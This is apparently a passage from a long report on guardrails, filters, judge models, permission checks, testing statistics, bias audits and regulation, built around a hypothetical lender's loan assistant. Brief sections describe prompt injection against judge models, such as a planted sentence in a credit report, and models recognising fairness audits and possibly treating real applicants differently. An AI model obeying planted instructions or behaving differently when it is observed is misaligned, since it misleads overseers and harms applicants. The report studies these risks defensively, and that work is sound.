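Whether a prescription is safe depends on the patient. Ibuprofen is safe for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone who has kidney problems or takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A filter that checks only the prescription must either allow ibuprofen for everyone, including these patients, or block it for everyone.

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,001 artificial cases for testing guardrails on this problem. Each combines a prescription with 20 facts about a patient. The researchers trained 12 models on some of the cases and tested them on 729 others, which involved 11 drugs absent from the training set. The table shows sensitivity and the false-positive rate for five of the models. The trained versions wrote out a check of the patient's details before giving a verdict.

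| Model | Sensitivity, untrained | False positives, untrained | Sensitivity, trained | False positives, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 97.4% | 80.3% | 95.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.5% | 28.0% | 96.6% | 10.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 92.3% | 38.6% | 97.4% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.2% | 15.0% | 96.0% | 7.2% |

Before training, one version of Llama Guard passed almost everything and the other flagged most of the safe prescriptions. The untrained models made little use of the patient's details, since deleting them barely changed the verdicts. Even MedGemma, which Google trained on medical material, flagged more than a third of the safe prescriptions.

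Training helped a great deal, but the best models still missed 2% to 4% of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 7% to 12% of safe ones. About half the test cases were unsafe, far more than a hospital should expect. If 20 of 1,000 prescriptions were unsafe, the trained Qwen3 14B would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 71 of the other 980, so nearly four in five of its alerts would be false. The artificial records were also tidier than real ones. In Khosravi and colleagues' test on real patients' data, the trained models found most of the hazards, but false alarms remained a problem. The researchers say nobody should use the models for care without a doctor's oversight.

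A guardrail can make the result worse even when it flags a question correctly. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guardrails that screen high-risk medical questions before a model receives them. They sometimes replaced a good refusal tailored to the question with a standard one. A patient who asks about taking double the prescribed dose might learn only that the system can't help, when the model would have explained the danger.

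### Refusals and costs in production

Developers report much lower false-positive rates for filters that cover a narrow subject. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters aimed mainly at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The next version refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use and added about 1% to computing costs.

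Most of the reduction in computation comes from splitting the work into two stages. A probe on the model's activations screens every exchange. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier that reads the user's request and the model's reply together. The probe's threshold for flagging has to be low because the second stage never receives a harmful exchange that the probe misses. Many false alarms are acceptable because each one leads only to a closer check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the complete system needs one-fortieth of the computing power of a classifier that reads every exchange.

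A lender that rents its model can't add a probe, but it can copy the design by putting a small classifier in front of a slower one.

Average refusal rates can hide large differences between groups of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from the broad MMLU exam but 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. A hospital's poisons unit could therefore face far more refusals than the average customer and should measure how often the filter wrongly flags its own questions.

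Determined users have got past tested filters, and Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

### Judges that read a written policy

A judge model receives the policy and the text to check. It usually writes out some reasoning before returning a verdict. If the lender changed its policy, the judge could apply the new version the same day, without retraining. OpenAI recommends this approach when risks change quickly, when a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when a deployer has too few labelled examples to train one.

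Applying several policies at once is difficult. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives a judge credit for a text only if the judge labels it correctly under every policy. The larger of OpenAI's two open judges did so for 46.3% of texts, and the company's internal judge for 52.2%. The low scores partly reflect this strict marking. With ten independent policies, for example, a judge that was right 92.6% of the time on each would be right on all ten only 46.3% of the time. The lender may get better results by checking one rule at a time, though this would cost more.

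OpenAI has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a judge. Judges are also slow and compute-intensive. In some recent launches, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to this kind of safety reasoning. It reduces this load by using small classifiers to select what the judge reads, and in some cases it runs the judge in the background so that users don't have to wait. Speed matters less for the lender, whose letters can wait an hour.

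A judge can misapply a vague policy, and it is also vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI tested its open judges as chatbots, a use it does not recommend, and had users try to make them print a forbidden phrase. The smaller judge resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model OpenAI built it from. A sentence planted in a credit report could therefore mislead the judge as well as the lender's assistant.

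### Guardrails that reason before deciding

Developers have also trained guardrails such as GuardReasoner to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They hope this will improve the decisions and leave a record that people can check.

However, a guardrail's verdict can contradict its reasoning. Wang and colleagues found cases where the reasoning identified a harmful request but the verdict was "safe", and others where the reasoning supported allowing the text but the verdict was "unsafe". In the lender's case, a guardrail might write that a letter reveals the internal credit score and then approve it.

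Evaluators scored each response on whether its reasoning applied the policy correctly and whether its verdict followed from that reasoning. Guardrails were less accurate on cases with low scores. ConsisGuard's training reduced both kinds of disagreement, first by using only high-scoring examples and then by adjusting the activations involved in the reasoning and the verdict. But better agreement did not always mean better decisions. Another training method scored higher than ConsisGuard on agreement (9.65 against 9.36 on the prompt tests) but had a slightly lower F1 (80.7% against 81.6%).

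OpenAI likewise warns that its judges' reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that do not reflect the policy in the prompt. An auditor who reads only the reasoning could therefore misunderstand what the guardrail enforces. The lender could at least have software compare the reasoning's conclusion with the verdict and send mismatches to a person.

Reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy either. Islam and colleagues write that existing reasoning guardrails do not consistently beat simpler ones, and their own experiment supports this. They trained the same Llama model on three datasets and tested each version on all three. With standard training to reason before giving a verdict, the model had a lower F1 than without reasoning in all nine comparisons, by 0.2 to 28.6 points.

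They suggest, plausibly, that this happens because standard training gives every token equal weight, so a long passage of reasoning counts for far more than the single word "safe" or "unsafe". To give the verdict more weight, they averaged the errors separately for each part of the output. They also had the model argue that the prompt was safe, argue that it was unsafe, and then compare the two arguments. With both changes, the model beat the version without reasoning in eight of the nine comparisons.

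They did not apply the new weighting to a model without reasoning, though, so the weighting may explain some or all of the gain. The new guardrail's best score on ToxicChat was 82.3%, barely above the 82.2% scored by a 2023 classifier that doesn't reason.

The medical results are more encouraging. Khosravi and colleagues first trained their models to write a general rationale, then to go through the patient's details and state the evidence for each risk before flagging it. The second stage of training lowered the false-positive rate in 9 of 12 models. Neither extra training on the original rationales nor a ready-made check in the prompt had this effect. Judging a prescription takes several steps that depend on each other, such as working out kidney function, finding the relevant dose limit and comparing it with the prescribed dose. Written reasoning tends to help with tasks like that, but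 it may add little when a guardrail only has to recognise a threat.

### Checking an answer against its sources

A source-support check compares the model's answer with the documents it should rest on. It typically splits the answer into claims, looks for a passage that bears on each one, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. Ordinary code can check quotations and copied figures, but a second model has to judge whether a passage supports any other kind of claim.

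Suppose the refusal letter mentions a missed card payment in March, but the credit report shows it in May. A good checker would flag the date, but a weaker one might accept the claim because the report does contain a missed payment. Checkers can also easily flag correct claims. One that looks only for matching text would flag the figure of 38%, which the assistant correctly calculated from the applicant's income and payments, because it appears in none of her documents.

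This kind of check cannot catch some errors. A letter can pass even if it repeats a mistake in the credit report or leaves out the main reason for the refusal.

*CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a medical system that checks for invented content separately from dangerous advice. The researchers tested the check for invented content on 200 questions from MedHallu, a test that gives one true and one invented answer to each question. This design shows clearly whether a checker can tell the two apart. But invented answers should be much rarer in a working system, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false. A second model can also be unreliable even when it is given the right answer, as the jury in Li and colleagues' computer security study showed.

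### Permission checks on actions

When a model can operate other software, a deployer can place a check between the two. The check applies a set of rules to each proposed action and its details, such as the amount and payee of a transfer, and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a person". The lender might let its assistant read files and save draft letters, require approval for changes to a customer's bank details, and deny any attempt to release funds.

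Unlike a written instruction, a rule enforced by software works regardless of what the model has read or written. For example, payment software that refuses any transfer without a recorded approval would have stopped the unapproved payments in Lee and colleagues' scenarios.

Deployers often rely on instructions alone. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules in instruction files for coding agents and estimated that only 4.4% had a matching built-in control. The rest work only if the model follows them. An automatic classifier had put the share at 16.6%, but human reviewers rejected about two thirds of the matches it found. The share of rules with a matching control may be different in banks, which have long controlled who can approve a payment.

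Permission checks have weaknesses of their own. A permission may be too broad, for example if an assistant that needs to add notes to customer records can also change addresses. Two permitted actions can also combine into a forbidden one. An assistant that may edit a supplier's bank details and schedule routine payments could send money to the wrong account without exceeding either permission. Permission checks also don't assess whether an allowed action is a good decision. They will pass a loan that a loan officer approved based on a misread bank statement. And if a check requires a person's approval too often, that person may start approving requests without reading them.

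### Where guardrails work best

Blocking a particular kind of text is much easier than ensuring that advice is good. In discussing HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that there are "essentially limitless ways to give bad medical advice". HealthBench penalises an unsafe statement only if doctors listed it in advance for that question, and a guardrail that works from a list of prohibited statements has the same limitation. The paper also notes that another test, MedSafetyBench, covers medical ethics and harmful requests, such as asking for help to forge a medical licence. *CareGuardAI* uses that test to assess its safety check, but a filter could block every such request and still let through advice to take a wrong dose.

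Guardrails work well when a deployer can define narrowly what is prohibited and collect realistic examples of it. Anthropic's filters reached a low refusal rate on one group of subjects, after testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking them. The lender could aim for a similar result with a filter that catches letters disclosing its internal credit score. It knows each applicant's score, so code can search for the number and a classifier only has to catch descriptions of it.

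Guardrails are also effective when software can intercept an action before it takes effect. The lender can stop its assistant from releasing £15,000 without a loan officer's approval, and it doesn't need a classifier to do so. It can deny the assistant's account permission to make transfers and have the payment system check for the officer's approval before any money moves.

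## What checks on outputs cannot establish

Some critics of these controls argue that checks on text would be inadequate however much they improved. Five arguments support this view. The least important to a deployer like the lender is a mathematical theorem, though it sounds the most decisive.

### A theorem about perfect guardrails

Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings of text. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output, then blocks the output or passes it. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every string whether the policy forbids it.

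Half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose a perfect guard exists, and take any string *w*. The model can produce *w* from some prompt, so a program can try combinations of prompts and random draws one after another until it finds one that yields *w*. Running the guard on that prompt and *w* then gives the correct answer, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy. Therefore, if no such algorithm exists, no perfect guard exists either.

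Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many errors. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many outputs, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

No guard can perfectly enforce a policy against computer programs that would delete a customer database. A program could run an arbitrary calculation first and delete the database only if the calculation ends. To judge every such program correctly, the guard would have to determine which calculations end, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in every case. Perfect enforcement is also impossible for a policy that forbids all false statements of arithmetic and no true ones. A perfect guard does exist for a list of banned phrases, because an algorithm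 can always check whether an output contains one.

The theorem has little bearing on the lender's letters, because a real model stops at some maximum length and so has a finite number of possible outputs. Every finite set is decidable. In principle, a huge table could hold the right verdict for each output.

The theorem also doesn't set a minimum for the average error. Some list of a model's most likely outputs covers more than 99.9% of what it writes. A guard that passed the permitted outputs on that list and blocked everything else would let nothing forbidden through, and would wrongly block a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time. Nobody could compile such a list, but because one exists, undecidability alone doesn't force a high error rate.

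Limits on actions can also still be enforced exactly. No guard can determine from the text of every program whether it will delete the database, but a permission check can block the delete command itself. This works only if someone names the harmful actions in advance and the system can intercept all of them. It doesn't help when the harm comes from text that someone reads.

A low average error is also poor protection against an attacker, who looks for the cases the guard gets wrong. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in five succeeds, and each success costs £50,000, the expected loss is at least £10 per use, however well the guard handles ordinary text. This also holds for decidable policies.

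The theorem means that no vendor can truthfully make a general promise of perfect guardrails. The lender also faces a more practical problem, because a ban on "misleading advice" does not define a set of strings until someone says exactly what counts. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such rules as a tolerated error rate for a stated use and attacker, and the lender then has to measure the actual error rate.

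### Failures too rare for testing to find

If a fault occurs with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that *n* trials show no fault is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

They call the approximation the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper limit, not an estimate of the actual rate.

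| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9%, or about 1 in 4 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 520 | 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this calculation to eight public test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 responses, a test of that size has an 81% chance of finding nothing. Seven of the eight suites are still large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, so Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless.

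A failure rate that sounds low can still produce many failures. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives an example in which the limit on the failure rate works out to 0.5% per action. An agent that failed that often would make about five errors in 1,000 unattended actions and have a 99.3% chance of making at least one.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the lender tests 3,000 letters by running 120 applications 25 times each. Letters about the same application tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 3,000 letters provide only as much information as about 880 independent ones. Running the same 120 applications more times could never raise that number above 1,200.

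A clean test result also isn't firm evidence about real use unless the test resembles that use. Kaur compared the prompts in two public test sets with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By one measure of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent real attacks. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that if an agent completes ten tasks while a person approves each step, that is evidence about its failure rate under review, but the deployer wants to know what will happen without the reviewer.

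Skilled attackers can provide the same strength of evidence with much less testing than a fixed list of prompts requires. Suppose a team's attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attack then cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a system's fault rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But the attack's success rates are hard to know. To estimate the 90% figure, the team has to attack a system known to have the fault, and almost no developer reports such a figure.

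Developers often leave out even the exact number of failures or trials. In nine of their published safety documents, Kaur found only one result that gave both. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported rate of 0% without the number of trials may not mean zero failures, because the developer may have rounded it.

Testing can therefore support the lender's claims about fairly common faults, such as a wrong figure in one letter in 100, but it can't easily show that a disastrous error happens less than once in a million letters, because that would take about three million trials without one.

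### Filters that miss the same cases

A deployer whose filter misses some bad outputs can add another. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it is a standard principle in safety-critical technology, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes. How much it helps depends on which cases the second filter misses:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

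Suppose two filters each miss 5% of bad letters. If their errors are independent, both miss 5% × 5% = 0.25%, or 25 of every 10,000 bad letters. If the second filter misses 60% of the bad letters that the first missed, both miss 5% × 60% = 3%, or 300 of every 10,000. The second filter still misses only 5% overall, so testing it alone would not reveal the overlap.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different filters miss the same dangerous actions. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a filter should block. One filter was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and four language models acted as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did, because each judge missed about half of the actions the other missed. The text patterns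 missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent filters:

n = ln(P_both) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the filters' separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3. Pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 independent filters, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little.

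Judges may miss the same cases because those cases are hard for every judge, or because the judges share a blind spot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of text in Telugu, an Indian language, written in another script. If the input filter can't read it, the output filter may not be able to either. Yang could not separate the two causes. Hard cases explained between 32% and 62% of the excess shared misses, depending on the method.

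Language models also share errors on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on errors when they came from the same developer and when they were more accurate. Better judges may therefore be less useful as checks on each other.

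Fixed rules can miss many dangerous actions in cases they were not designed for. Yang's rules were not designed for cloud computing, and they missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in cloud cases. Even if two filters err independently, one that misses half of all dangerous actions will miss half of those the other lets through. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Yang did not test the filters against an attacker trying to defeat them. Yang also found no clear link between the rules' errors and the judges' errors, but could not prove that they were independent.

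The lender should therefore put letters with known faults through all its filters and count how many get past all of them. This brings back the problem of rare failures, since the lender can no longer multiply the results of a few separate tests to claim a very low rate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes an earlier result showing that, if errors may depend on each other in any way, testing the layers separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system. A probe on the model's activations might miss different cases from a filter that reads text, but Yang did not test one.

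### Faults that no single output reveals

A filter that reads refusal letters one at a time can't detect the kind of unequal treatment that Arcuschin and colleagues found, because each letter may cite true facts and follow the policy. The lender has to compare cases to find it.

A lender checking its assistant for bias can start with the outcomes of real applications. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, explain the "four-fifths rule" used in US employment, under which selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate is initial evidence of discrimination. If the lender approved 60% of one group and 45% of another, the ratio would be 75%, low enough to investigate by that standard. However, the groups may differ in income or debt, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the assistant treated similar people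 differently.

A counterfactual test that changes only the applicant's name is more direct. Economists ran such tests, called correspondence audits, on human employers long before language models existed. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

However, the result of an audit can depend on its design. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each request asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a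 ranking of four people.

They did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a clear difference after correction for the number of tests. But a candidate's place in the list had a measurable effect. Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average, about twice the largest racial effect on the same measure. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that list order mattered about as much as race. An auditor who always listed candidates from one group first could mistake the effect of list order for a preference for that group.

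Two other results show that an audit can mislead. The models ranked the four candidates equal every time when only their names differed, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the equal rankings may not reflect fairness. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. A model that recognises an audit might treat real applicants differently.

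Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly misread one of their tests. In the raw results, rewording the instructions seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 against Black candidates. But the groups had received different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 when the comparison used the same ones.

Their study doesn't show that the models are fair. When they planted biases in the triage rankings to test their method, it recovered 0.48 of a 0.50-place difference but could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The audit also signalled race only through names, used just 12 basic profiles in each field, and turned off the models' reasoning where possible. Arcuschin and colleagues used other models and more direct signals, so their finding of bias could also be correct.

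Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that six small open models gave women weaker job recommendations when the advertisement used competitive, dominance-oriented language. The study labeled each candidate's gender explicitly, which is less realistic than signaling it with a name. Still, an employer that audited its model with one neutrally worded advertisement could miss such an effect.

This argument is a reason not to rely on filters that read one output at a time. An audit across cases uses only inputs and outputs, so the argument does not show that the lender needs access to the model's internals. The lender should vary the order and wording of its tests, check each format the assistant will use, and plant a known bias to see whether the audit finds it.

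### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

A human reviewer may catch errors that software misses, but people tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias and first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The difference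 after adjustment was 14 percentage points.

If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points each. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger. But the trial had no group working without the model, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

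Other experiments suggest that wrong AI advice can make clinicians less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also found that accuracy was lower with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

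The best evidence in favour of human review comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, some without help and others with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. When the model was wrong, they gave its diagnosis in only 30% of cases. The figure was 25% to 31% for radiologists who saw a short answer and 63% to 80% for those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses.

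Part of the chain of thought's advantage may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with a chain of thought and 75% with a short answer. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the chain of thought showed no significant benefit. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased model outputs removed much of the benefit for less experienced doctors, and additional chain of thought did not restore it.

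A radiologist can check a written argument against the image even if the argument does not reflect the model's computation. The loan officer can check the 38% against the bank statements, but she can't tell from one file whether a different postcode would have changed the recommendation. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that favoured certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

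A deployer can reduce the problem by changing the order of steps in the review. Clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The lender could have its officer record a provisional decision before she opens the recommendation.

Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT-5.1's advice, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case from three other language models scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because other models are more likely to share a model's own mistakes than errors that researchers inserted.

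Reviewers can also reject good advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that highly trained experts are especially prone to overriding accurate algorithms. It cites a review of 52 studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone.

A deployer therefore shouldn't count a case as caught just because it sent the case to a human reviewer. In Yang's study, counting these referrals differently reversed five conclusions about the filters. The lender can test its reviewers the way it would test a filter, by adding files with known errors to their normal work and counting how many they correct.

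### The comparison with medicine and aviation

Defenders of external checks reply that society already relies on things it understands only partly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown it was effective. Airlines trust aircraft based on tests and service records. On this view, the lender needs good evidence about how its assistant behaves, and an explanation of the model's computation would be helpful but not essential.

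The comparison with medicine holds for errors common enough to measure. If a large trial on representative files showed that the assistant erred in 3% of cases and loan officers in 5%, the lender would have a good reason to use it without knowing how it worked. Kaur draws the same lesson from the history of drugs. Regulators once treated small trials without observed harm as evidence of safety, until disasters such as thalidomide led them to require larger, planned trials. They concluded that a trial supports claims only in proportion to its statistical power.

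A drug trial measures the outcome that matters, or a substitute that researchers have shown to predict it. Many AI tests measure neither. For example, a high score on medical exam questions is useful evidence about patients only if it predicts how they fare.

A drug's active ingredient also stays the same after approval, while a rented model may change. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had served the request. A hospital that did not save that field would have been relying on tests of a different model without knowing it.

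People can also adapt their attacks to a model's weaknesses, so a deployer has to keep testing it. Doctors similarly monitor bacterial resistance and change treatments, because once bacteria become resistant, the original trial results no longer reflect how well the drug works.

Aviation is a limited precedent for relying on output checks, because its engineers combine tests with analysis of how each component works and how it can fail. The usual target for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems is about one in a billion flight hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by testing a program would take about three billion runs without a failure.

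Such analysis can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose engineers prove that a program works on all but one in a million of the inputs it will receive. To show that it fails on fewer than one in a billion overall, they need only show that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the remaining inputs, which takes about 3,000 test runs on those inputs without a failure. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large language model's decisions, but engineers can prove it about ordinary code around the model, such as the payment system's check for a loan officer's approval. The lender should therefore rely on such code wherever an error would be disastrous.

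The comparison also leaves out the need to give reasons. A doctor can justify prescribing a drug from trial results without knowing why it worked for a particular patient. But the lender has to tell the applicant why it refused her loan, and it can't get that reason from its assistant's average accuracy.

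## What regulators require and how far these controls supply it

Suppose the invented British lender also offers its loan in the United States and the European Union. The rules there impose duties, and the lender has to choose evidence that it has met them. The rules rarely mention prompts, chains of thought or guardrails.

### True reasons for a refusal

In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision, or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal policy or a failed credit score, according to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions. A letter that says only "you did not meet our lending criteria" therefore breaks the rule.

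*Comment for 1002.9*, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the regulation, requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. This is less than full faithfulness, which also covers how each factor affected the answer. But a lender that uses a credit score can't leave out any scored factor that was a principal reason.

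A reason drafted by the assistant can break this rule even if every fact in it is true. Suppose the letter cites the applicant's debt share of 38%, but the missed card payment decided the case. She might spend a year paying down her debts, apply again and be refused again. If her postcode decided the case, the letter would also hide possible discrimination. The 38% is not a principal reason just because the assistant "considered" it by reading the figure and writing about it. The tests of faithfulness showed that a chain of thought can discuss a factor that had no effect on the answer.

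The commentary has separate rules for scoring systems and human judgment, and a language model fits neither well. Regulation B treats any system that is not a statistically sound credit score as "judgmental", which probably includes the assistant. For such systems, the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. If the loan officer examines the file herself and refuses the loan because of the debt share, the debt share is the true reason, regardless of what led to the assistant's recommendation. If she approves the draft letter without examining the file, the lender has no human reasons to report and can't be sure what the assistant's reasons were.

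On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that had directly addressed complex models (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*; Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). In Circular 2022-03, it had stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it had warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

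The withdrawal removed an explanation of lenders' duty, but the duty remains because Regulation B and its commentary are still in place. The withdrawal covered 67 documents and is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice did not dispute the documents' content.

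A scorecard makes compliance much easier, but the lender still has to choose the principal reasons. The CFPB accepts several methods for this, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. On the scorecard described earlier, the applicant lost 27 points for her debt share and 15 for the missed payment. The table adds invented averages.

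| Factor | Points she lost | Average loss, people who just passed | Average loss, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt share | 27 | 28.5 | 12 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 10.5 | 4 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant did worse only on missed payments, so that is the reason to report. Compared with all applicants, she did worse by 15 points on debt share and 11 on missed payments, so debt share would be the main reason. A letter based on either comparison would be accurate because the lender scored both factors.

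### Meaningful information about an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When the decision rests on a contract or consent, she can also ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

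These rules may still apply to a lender when a loan officer makes the final decision. In its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the assistant's recommendation could count as the decision if the officer nearly always follows it.

The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information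 to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

A raw chain of thought falls short of this standard because it may run to thousands of words and may not describe what the model actually did. Summarizing it makes it shorter but doesn't make it a more accurate account of what the model did.

The Court also suggested that a company may be able to meet the duty by telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This form of explanation suits language models better, and the lender can produce it with a counterfactual test. In this invented example, the lender runs each of four versions of the file 100 times and counts the approvals.

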